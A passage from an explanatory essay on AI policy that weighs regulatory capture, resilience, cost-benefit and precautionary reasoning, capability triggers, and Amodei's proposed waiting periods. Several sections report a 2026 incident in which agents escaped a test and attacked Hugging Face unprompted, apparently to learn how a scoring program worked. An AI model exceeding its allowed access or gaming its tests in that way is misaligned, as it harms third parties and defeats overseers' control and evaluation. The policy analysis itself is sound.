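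The interviewees reported that companies also pressed for rules on particular uses instead of rules on general-purpose models. Favoring use-based rules therefore offers no protection against regulatory capture, though the lobbying does not discredit the rules themselves. Start-ups have lobbied too. Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company.

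Calls to wait for better evidence can serve companies' interests too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers who wanted AI policy to rest on science and evidence. Five of them, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. They may have been right about the evidence, but readers would have wanted to know about those ties.

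*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the large firms, although it opposes a single government regulator. It describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for legal barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, would use a regulator to protect their own business.

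The companies' support for some laws still needs explaining. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, after opposing similar earlier efforts, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The law would do little to hold back start-ups, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It might still help the largest companies compete with medium-sized ones. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.025% at one with $20 billion.

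A former congressional staffer offered Wei and colleagues another explanation: a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Such a law would be mild, and the public would lose whatever protection a stricter one might have given.

Amodei has asked Congress for more than this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". If the whole industry were using his warnings to win protection from competitors, more companies would presumably support him. Anthropic could still expect to gain from his proposals, so legislators should judge them by what they would require and of whom.

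### Power in fewer hands

Control over models could concentrate power even if no company lobbied for it. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get all their information through AI. In his essay, Howard similarly feared that safety rules would leave the full models with a few companies.

If a government let only three companies train frontier models and banned downloadable ones, every bank, school and newspaper would depend on those three for its best AI. A flaw in one model could affect thousands of products at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of computer worms in the 2000s, which spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. Only the companies' own researchers could study the models closely, so outsiders would find it harder to check the claims that had justified the restrictions.

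The government would gain power as well, since it could threaten to withdraw a licence from a company that displeased it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall the American government's response to encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them. The government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports, proposed giving itself a secret way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

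Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it responds to harm that officials only expect, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Officials can bypass that process even without a law on frontier models. Brennen reports that the Trump administration has opposed state rules on frontier models while restricting or delaying some releases on national-security grounds. A statute that specified when officials could restrict or delay a release, and let companies appeal, would give the government less arbitrary power than it has now.

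The criticism applies to some rules on development much more than to others. A licensing requirement limits who may build a model, whereas a duty to report break-ins or admit auditors does not reduce the number of companies and gives outsiders some check on them. Power would be concentrated even without regulation, because few companies can afford to train frontier models.

Making models freely available spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The choice is therefore partly between the dangers of what a few powerful people might do with AI and what many people, or the AI itself, might do. Chan and colleagues worry about leaders with obedient AI as well as an intelligence explosion, so people on both sides of the extinction debate can share LeCun's concern, even if they disagree about downloadable models.

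### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think the warnings lead governments to the wrong remedy. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to remain in control. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

Their main reason is that an AI system will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get the chance to do anything worse. More sophisticated systems might behave well only until they had gained enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering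 problem and think AI can help people detect it.

They also doubt that developers can make a model refuse to help criminals, because the model often has no information about how its output will be used. In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal may have asked the model only for a persuasive message, as marketing departments do every day. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the attack whoever wrote the email. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences, which would hinder a bioterrorist whether or not AI had helped him.

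Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means acting in advance to reduce the damage a shock does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls on chips and bans on downloadable models. They expect such limits to need more and more surveillance, because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. When the limits fail, a society that relied on them has little other protection.

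In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with older programs that search software for flaws. These programs have for years worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They did not ruin computer security, because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to the most advanced AI might help briefly, since defenders could use the delay to prepare. But they think downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so they want governments to spend that time strengthening hospitals, schools and power grids.

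They admit that governments have been bad at building resilience. It requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies and industries, whereas restricting a few AI companies may take only a presidential order. They are candid about why their favoured policy has made so little progress, but their explanation also makes the policy less reassuring.

Resilience also has to work in many places. Suppose an agent attacks 100 hospitals, each has a 99% chance of keeping it out, and the attempts are independent. The chance that every hospital succeeds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so at least one will probably fail. A safeguard in the model could protect all 100 at once, but it would protect none of them from a copy of the model whose safeguard someone had removed, so a cautious government would want both safeguards and resilience.

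Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to concentrate on how AI is used, but their list of measures worth taking whatever AI turns out to be includes developer transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are the main contents of SB 53. A review of their essay in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, and predicts that people will misinterpret the phrase "normal technology".

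### Whether the 2026 incidents count against resilience

Both essays came out before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but some of what happened supports them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that Hugging Face said it had detected and contained the intruder itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", but observes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. A writer for WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, blames people for failing to control the agents and denies that the attack was too fast for anyone to stop.

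Other victims did less well, as two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology had run exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a frontier company, and found that existing ways of monitoring and responding lagged well behind what models could do. These failures are a reason to spend more on resilience, but also a reason not to rely on it yet.

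The incident weakens the robot example more. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, OpenAI should have shut down and redesigned its agents when staff noticed them misbehaving in May, but it kept testing until the July attack. A company in a hurry may not stop when it sees early misbehaviour, so a law may have to require it to.

Such a law wouldn't be nonproliferation, because a rule about containing dangerous tests doesn't limit who may build a model. A licensing system might not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI would surely have held a licence. The incidents therefore weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that companies will catch dangerous behaviour early, but not their case against restricting the technology to a few firms.

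Someone can also accept their policies and reject their view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because when a technology is unusually powerful, it is especially important that the United States and its allies not slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their means of attack.

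### Lind and the conservative critics

The American writer Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from the development of AI. He rejects both self-regulation by the industry and a comprehensive new law, mainly because both treat AI as a single technology. He sees AI as a tool with separate applications in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security.

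Lind finds it significant that Trump and Lina Khan agree on this, because Khan fought large companies when she ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Trump did say that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with anything bad. But Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and added that government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". She was warning officials not to neglect existing laws, which is weaker than saying those laws are enough.

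Lind's approach suits a hiring program or a diagnostic tool, which a regulator in the relevant field can examine. It works less well for the July incident, because OpenAI's agents were not working in medicine, commerce or any other field with its own regulator when they escaped from a test. It was also unclear under existing law whether anyone had committed a crime. Lind allows for modifications, which might include a duty to contain such tests, so he may be closer to supporters of modest frontier rules than his title suggests.

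Other conservatives disagree with him or with one another. According to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Trump has called the insiders' warnings a "HOAX", while the Republican governors of Florida and Utah are pursuing their own rules. The article also notes that Trump's family business has invested heavily in AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* defends state AI laws from a conservative position, noting that only 26 of the 1,136 bills introduced in 2025 became laws that directly regulate AI companies.

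### If the danger is real

Regulatory capture is a concern whether the risk is large or small. If the danger is real, a company has a better excuse for proposing a law that suits it, and a weak law does more harm to everyone else. The sensible response is to change who advises the government and who checks the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for research. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* suggests binding rules for dealings between officials and the industry, drawing on experience with tobacco, medicines and oil.

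The objection to concentrated power also still applies, though a government might have to accept more concentration. If people could use a downloadable model to build a successor that nobody could control, the government would have a strong reason to limit who had the model. It would then matter even more who supervised the few companies that still had it.

The claim that the warnings distract from what matters depends much more on the risk being small, because time spent on a serious danger isn't wasted. Even if the risk is large, Gebru and her colleagues would be right that a rejected job applicant or an underpaid worker should not have to wait for help until people agree about superintelligence. But that is a reason to pass laws to protect them as well, and opponents of those laws, including many who think the risk of extinction is nonsense, have been a bigger obstacle than the people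 who fear it.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their recommendations also differ in how much they depend on AI staying controllable. Better-defended hospitals and prompt incident reports would help whether or not AI might escape human control. Promoting downloadable models would help if AI stays controllable but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Of all the positions, Lind's reliance on existing law depends most on the risk being small, because prosecutors and courts act mostly after harm has occurred and might have no power to act after a permanent loss of control.

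## How much weight law can give to an uncertain catastrophe

Whether a government can reasonably ignore a small risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how much it would cost to reduce the risk. Economists combine these in an expected-value test. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do harm H, and a rule costing C would remove a share r of the risk. On average, the rule prevents harm worth p × r × H, so it is worthwhile if p is greater than C / (r × H).

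In a hypothetical case, a rule on how AI companies test their models would cost $20 billion over ten years and remove 10% of the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. A tenth of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, and $20 billion is 2% of that, so the rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster in those ten years is above 2%. Legislators who put that chance at 1% and 3% should therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule.

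If the catastrophe is extinction, almost any cost can look justified. At $10 million a life, the figure used in the punitive damages example, H is $80,000 trillion, and the same rule breaks even at a probability of one in 400,000. A rule costing $2 trillion would break even at one in 40,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever have been born, which makes H even larger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

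But an enormous H counts just as heavily against a rule that increases the risk. Suppose strict rules in some countries pushed research into less careful ones, and so raised the risk by 1% of its original size. If the chance of extinction had been 1%, the rules would do $8 trillion of expected harm. A legislator who thought a rule equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or to raise it by 10% could not justify the rule at any value of p. So for extinction, knowing whether a rule reduces the risk may matter more than knowing how likely the disaster is.

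C must also include any benefits that people lose. If the rule delayed medicines and other products worth $500 billion, its full cost would be $520 billion, and the break-even probability for the $10 trillion disaster would rise from 2% to 52%. The lost benefits might include protection against other disasters. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and they doubt that its potential risks are "more infinite" than its potential benefits.

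### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of extinction risk good enough to use in such a calculation. They say a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they can examine, which a number alone does not provide. They don't object to forecasting in general.

Car insurers can justify their estimates because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust an impact would need to raise to ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting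 estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main example is a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. If the two groups had given the same answers about the $10 trillion disaster, the hypothetical rule would pass using the experts' figure and fail using the forecasters'.

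Past accuracy can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, her answers differ from the other forecaster's on only one event in a hundred, and even then the difference barely affects her score. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

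They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it. The same scoring method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

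One reply is that refusing to estimate p is also a choice. A legislature that accepts the other figures in the invented case and votes the rule down is acting as if p were below 2%, even if nobody mentions a probability. The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about traffic and strangers. The inference is valid, but it gives no reason to trust the probabilities inferred from either the dogs' decisions or the legislature's vote.

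The reply works better against Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That burden seems fair for a rule that stops people from building models, but it is less persuasive for a modest duty to isolate a dangerous test.

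Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows why it matters whether an estimate assumes that governments will act. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction might be low. That low estimate wouldn't justify doing nothing, because it assumes they will act. For the same reason, the p in the test has to be the risk without the rule.

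A rough range is sometimes enough to decide whether to regulate. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. If experts agreed only that p was between 3% and 30%, the invented rule would pass. If they could say only that it was between 0.1% and 10%, the test would be inconclusive, because that range includes the break-even point. Sunstein accepts that the method fails completely when both the harm and the benefits could be anything from nothing to almost unlimited and nobody can say how likely each outcome is.

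### The precautionary principle

A government that can't use probabilities might choose to be careful. The precautionary principle makes caution a rule, but its best-known versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity.

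Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, doesn't object to the Rio version, but he argues that the strong version gives no guidance because every option carries some risk. It ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between" (Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). For example, a regulator who must avoid every unproven risk could neither allow nor block the release of a model that is very good at finding security holes. Releasing it might help a criminal break into a hospital's systems, while withholding it might leave the hospital's own staff unable to find the hole first.

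Sunstein argues that people still find the precautionary principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, so they pay more attention to a new danger than to a benefit that never arrives. For example, incident reports will not include a patient who dies because a treatment was delayed.

The Wingspread statement also called for examining all the alternatives, including no action, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. This partly answers Sunstein, but it makes the principle much less distinctive, since cost-benefit analysis also compares alternatives. The EU's version already involves weighing the costs of acting and of not acting. Winter and Bullock say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models invokes this version.

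Sunstein himself defends a narrower principle for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that precautions against worst cases make sense when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected cost of an enormous loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all.

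The strictest rule for guarding against worst cases is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the other pays $50 or results in a slap on the wrist. A player who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to choose the second and give up the chance of an extra $50. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin only when reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is unacceptable and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

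AI policy does not easily meet the condition about gains because, Sunstein writes, eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the precaution would sacrifice. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. A duty to isolate hacking tests looks good by this standard, because it sacrifices little and might prevent something terrible. Sunstein also cautions that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now "look badly out of date".

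Maximin has a further weakness when the worst case is extinction. Most rules would make extinction less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without them. Under maximin, a rule that removes 90% of the risk therefore ranks no higher than one that removes none. Maximin is also expensive if a government applies it consistently. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 such hazards. At $20 billion each, precautions against 1,000 of them would cost $20 trillion.

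### What a model adds to existing dangers

Evidence can sometimes replace guesswork about p, for example by measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that an AI system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Suppose researchers ask 200 volunteers to break into a practice network. Half get search engines and ordinary hacking software, and the other half get the same tools plus a new model. If 3 people succeed in the first group and 8 in the second, the model has added about five percentage points to the success rate. If 8 had succeeded in each group, a law restricting the model would do little to reduce this danger, even if the model's answers looked frightening. California's SB 53 similarly excludes risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

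The test is a good defence against alarm over things criminals can already do, but its result depends on which tools count as existing. If ten successive models each add one percentage point to the risk and regulators compare each model only with the one before, none will look dangerous, though together they have added ten points.

Rare events are harder to measure. If each attempt to attack a model had a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would all fail about 13% of the time. One hundred failed attempts would therefore be weak evidence that the chance was below 2%, let alone below one in 400,000.

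The marginal-risk test barely fits loss of control, because search engines and older hacking software don't escape from their owners and so offer no baseline for comparison. All of the risk is marginal, and nobody can measure it by counting cases, because no AI system has yet permanently escaped. Comparing the techniques used against Hugging Face with those of human hackers would have revealed little that was new. The new element was that nobody had told the agents to attack. A regulator can study such early signs, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from them again takes judgement.

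### Rules that gather evidence

People who disagree about p may still agree that they would like to know more. Suppose one adviser tells a legislature that the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 0.5%, another says 5%, and the legislature can't tell who is right. If it gives them equal weight, the average is 2.75%, and the $20 billion rule has an expected net benefit of $7.5 billion. If it could find out who was right before deciding, it would adopt the rule only in the 5% case, where the net benefit is $30 billion. Since that case has a 50% chance, the expected net benefit would rise to $15 billion. The information is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion, provided that waiting for it does no harm.

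Collecting information can impose little burden by comparison. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most advanced AI systems and how they protected those systems from theft. Winter and Bullock put the burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but the companies already run many such tests. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

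A serious incident or the training of a large model might trigger a duty to report, as they already do in some state laws, and an agency would judge what the reports meant. Winter and Bullock also want employees to be able to warn a federal agency of a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have this kind of protection.

Such rules fail if the information can't settle the disagreement. A 5% risk spread over ten years is about 0.5% a year, so both advisers would expect a quiet first year and would learn little if it happened. Officials would do better to ask about warning signs, such as agents that get out of a test or hide from monitoring, and to have the advisers say beforehand which signs would change their minds. The danger might also arrive before the evidence does. Sunstein observes that a government short of information can't calculate the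 cost of delay either.

Legislators can gather evidence about their own laws too. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends requiring data collection on whether a law works and adding sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. He mentions proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them. Sunset clauses have a weakness when a law is meant to prevent a catastrophe, because years without a disaster may persuade legislators to let the law lapse, even if the law prevented one or the risk was growing.

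### Commitments triggered by a model's abilities

An if-then commitment takes effect when a model shows a particular ability. In an example Skladany quotes in *Adaptive AI Laws*, the developer of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that consumers had no easy way of getting that help. Such commitments appeal because people can accept the condition without agreeing on how likely it is. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach that point should expect little burden beyond the testing, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard in time.

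OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made pledges of this kind, and each company currently judges mostly its own models. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, thinks the pledges fall short because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide how much safety is enough. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient pledge. A law could fix these faults by setting the trigger publicly and having an independent tester decide whether a model had reached it.

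A law triggered by AI capabilities would still have to define the trigger well, which is difficult. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. A legal trigger based on exam scores might take effect when nothing dangerous had happened, and one based on a narrow hacking test might miss a model that was dangerous in other ways.

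The tester could also get the wrong answer. A company that wanted to stay below the trigger could give the model poor tools or too little time. The model's behaviour may also depend on how it interprets the test, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A tester therefore needs to look at how a model reached its result, and a sensible law would set the trigger some way below the ability that people fear.

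Tests for loss of control would also need to happen during training and before internal deployment, because a safeguard required only at release could come too late.

### Laws that adjust automatically

Skladany wants legislatures to go beyond single triggers and pass laws now whose requirements change with circumstances. Part of such a law might work like a decision tree. If research showed that AI harmed children's education, the law would limit their access to it, and if research showed a benefit, schools would get more money for it. Other parts would use sliding scales, such as background checks on engineers that become stricter as models become more powerful. For catastrophic risks, he suggests that the law might, past a certain point, forbid laboratories to connect AI that designs biological agents to robots that make them.

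A company could see in advance which duties its next model would bring, and a divided legislature would not have to pass a bill during an emergency. A statistical office could judge whether AI's effects on jobs or schools meant the law should change, but a testing body would again have to make that judgment for models.

Triggers based on harm suit slow problems much better than sudden ones. A law can raise unemployment benefits as jobs disappear, but one that tightens AI rules after a loss of control may do so too late. Even for slow problems the measure can be misleading, since a recession unrelated to AI might raise unemployment. The legislature also has to anticipate each scenario the law covers. Skladany answers that it can always amend the law, but according to Winter and Bullock, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

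Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency update the details. Their example is the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047. A few months after Newsom vetoed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. Winter and Bullock accept that giving unelected officials more say over a technology of great economic importance is a real drawback. They would limit it by keeping the agency's powers narrow and its officials answerable to elected politicians.

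### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock's broader proposal, radical optionality, is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. They start from the premise that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but some government oversight will be unavoidable, and the institutions to provide it will take years to build.

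Winter and Bullock's plan includes reporting duties and adaptable definitions. They would also give the US government's AI testing centre a firm legal basis and more money, protect models from foreign spies, and have the government hire far more experts, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists on call for emergencies. They oppose federal pre-emption of state laws until there are federal rules to replace them.

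The "radical" part of the proposal is its budget. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money would still be justified, given how much is at stake. This reasoning also made a $2 trillion rule look cheap in the extinction example, and it deserves the same suspicion here. It is less harmful in this case because they apply it only to public spending, not to measures that would slow innovation. If they are wrong about AI, the government will have spent too much on experts, but the public will not have lost any useful products.

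One worry is that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that tests, reports and skilled staff are much less open to abuse than emergency powers, which they deliberately left out. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation. Yet they concede that a government facing a real emergency might need to do some of the same things quickly.

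The proposal is vaguest about when governments should stop waiting. Winter and Bullock would have them act once regulation is clearly necessary, and leave that judgement to elected politicians and the agencies they oversee. They published the essay in April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. One politician could see that incident as the moment to act, and another as a reason to hire more experts and keep watching. An option is also useful only if a government can still use it later, and no agency could recall a stolen model or undo a permanent escape. A government that wanted to keep its options open would therefore need some binding rules early, at least on securing models and containing tests.

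## Proposals to license, delay or ban development

Securing models and containing tests does not limit what a company can build or how fast. Several proposals from 2026 would let the government hold back a model, and the strictest would permanently ban some kinds of AI.

### Asking a judge to stop a model

The mildest proposal is a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it builds on a framework that the company published in June. A company falls under the framework only if its models are very large and it also passes one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a start-up that builds frontier models but sells nothing, which California's law does not cover.

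Much of the draft resembles the state laws. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, in this case to the US Department of Commerce. The government could also halt a model's release or use, but only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would need approval from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

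Anthropic's draft therefore regulates developers but includes a test about consequences. The test protects companies from an official who dislikes a model for political reasons, but it is hard to meet. If the department had gone to court on the day in July when OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would have had to show that the same agents might soon do something much worse, because the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI could have answered that the agents had attacked only to learn how a scoring program worked.

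The standard is even harder to meet for a model that is dangerous because of what it helps to build. If the model speeds up research on a successor, and a later successor escapes, a judge may not consider the first model's risk near-term. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The draft's list, as Baker Botts describes it, omits automated research.

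### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei asked for considerably more than his company's draft contained. His outline of a federal law for frontier companies has five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
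2. A government agency or an approved outside body tests and audits the models. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match.

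The first two principles would cover internal deployment, which most existing rules barely address. The fifth avoids the problems of counting training operations, but it depends on someone measuring ability well. Amodei suggests no specific levels and would let a qualified body, such as the government's AI testing centre, set them.

He also wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noticed the mismatch. In Common Dreams, he is quoted as saying that the essay is sensible but that Anthropic has so far backed only the weaker bill. He suggests writing the law the essay describes and asking whether the company supports it.

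Even a strong law could work poorly in practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but suspects a reluctant company could game any such requirement. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He also reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have less than full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

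### How much a waiting period would slow development

The waiting period is the most unusual of the five principles. Anthropic already uses its models to help build later ones, and Amodei wants to stop this from becoming full recursive self-improvement, in which humans have no involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

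Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each new model, and its latest model does all the research. If work on the next model stopped during a 90-day wait, each model would take 210 days, and the company would finish five models in three years instead of nine.

The delay could be much smaller, because the company's older models could keep working. Suppose the new model does research twice as fast as the old one. During the 90-day wait, the old model would do work that would take the new one 45 days. The new model would then need 75 days to finish, making a cycle of 165 days. If the new model were ten times as fast, the old one would save it only 9 days, and the cycle would take 201 days. So the rule slows a company most when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

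A fixed wait also has more effect as research speeds up. If AI cut the cycle to 20 days, a company could produce 18 generations a year. With a 90-day wait, it could produce at most four a year if each model helped to build the next.

Some safety researchers think even that is too many. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. The arithmetic partly supports him, because a waiting period limits how often improvements come but not how large they are. If each of four generations were twice as capable as the last, the fourth would be sixteen times as capable as the company's starting model. Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, which helps only if the agency can recognise a dangerous improvement in time.

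A company could also avoid the wait by taking smaller steps. Ten successive models, each 7% more capable than the last, would nearly double capability. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model safer, but it may also make the model better at research. Evaluators inside the company could check how its staff were using the new model, though they would often have to judge what the work was for.

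Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. In the example with a model twice as fast as the old one, that would add only a week to the cycle. The company has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News notes that small-scale research continues. Anthropic could reverse either decision at any time, whereas a law would bind it and its competitors.

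### Permission to train and release

Under a licensing system, a company may not go ahead until it has shown its model is safe enough. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe three American systems that Congress could copy. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a medicine from laboratory research through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it.

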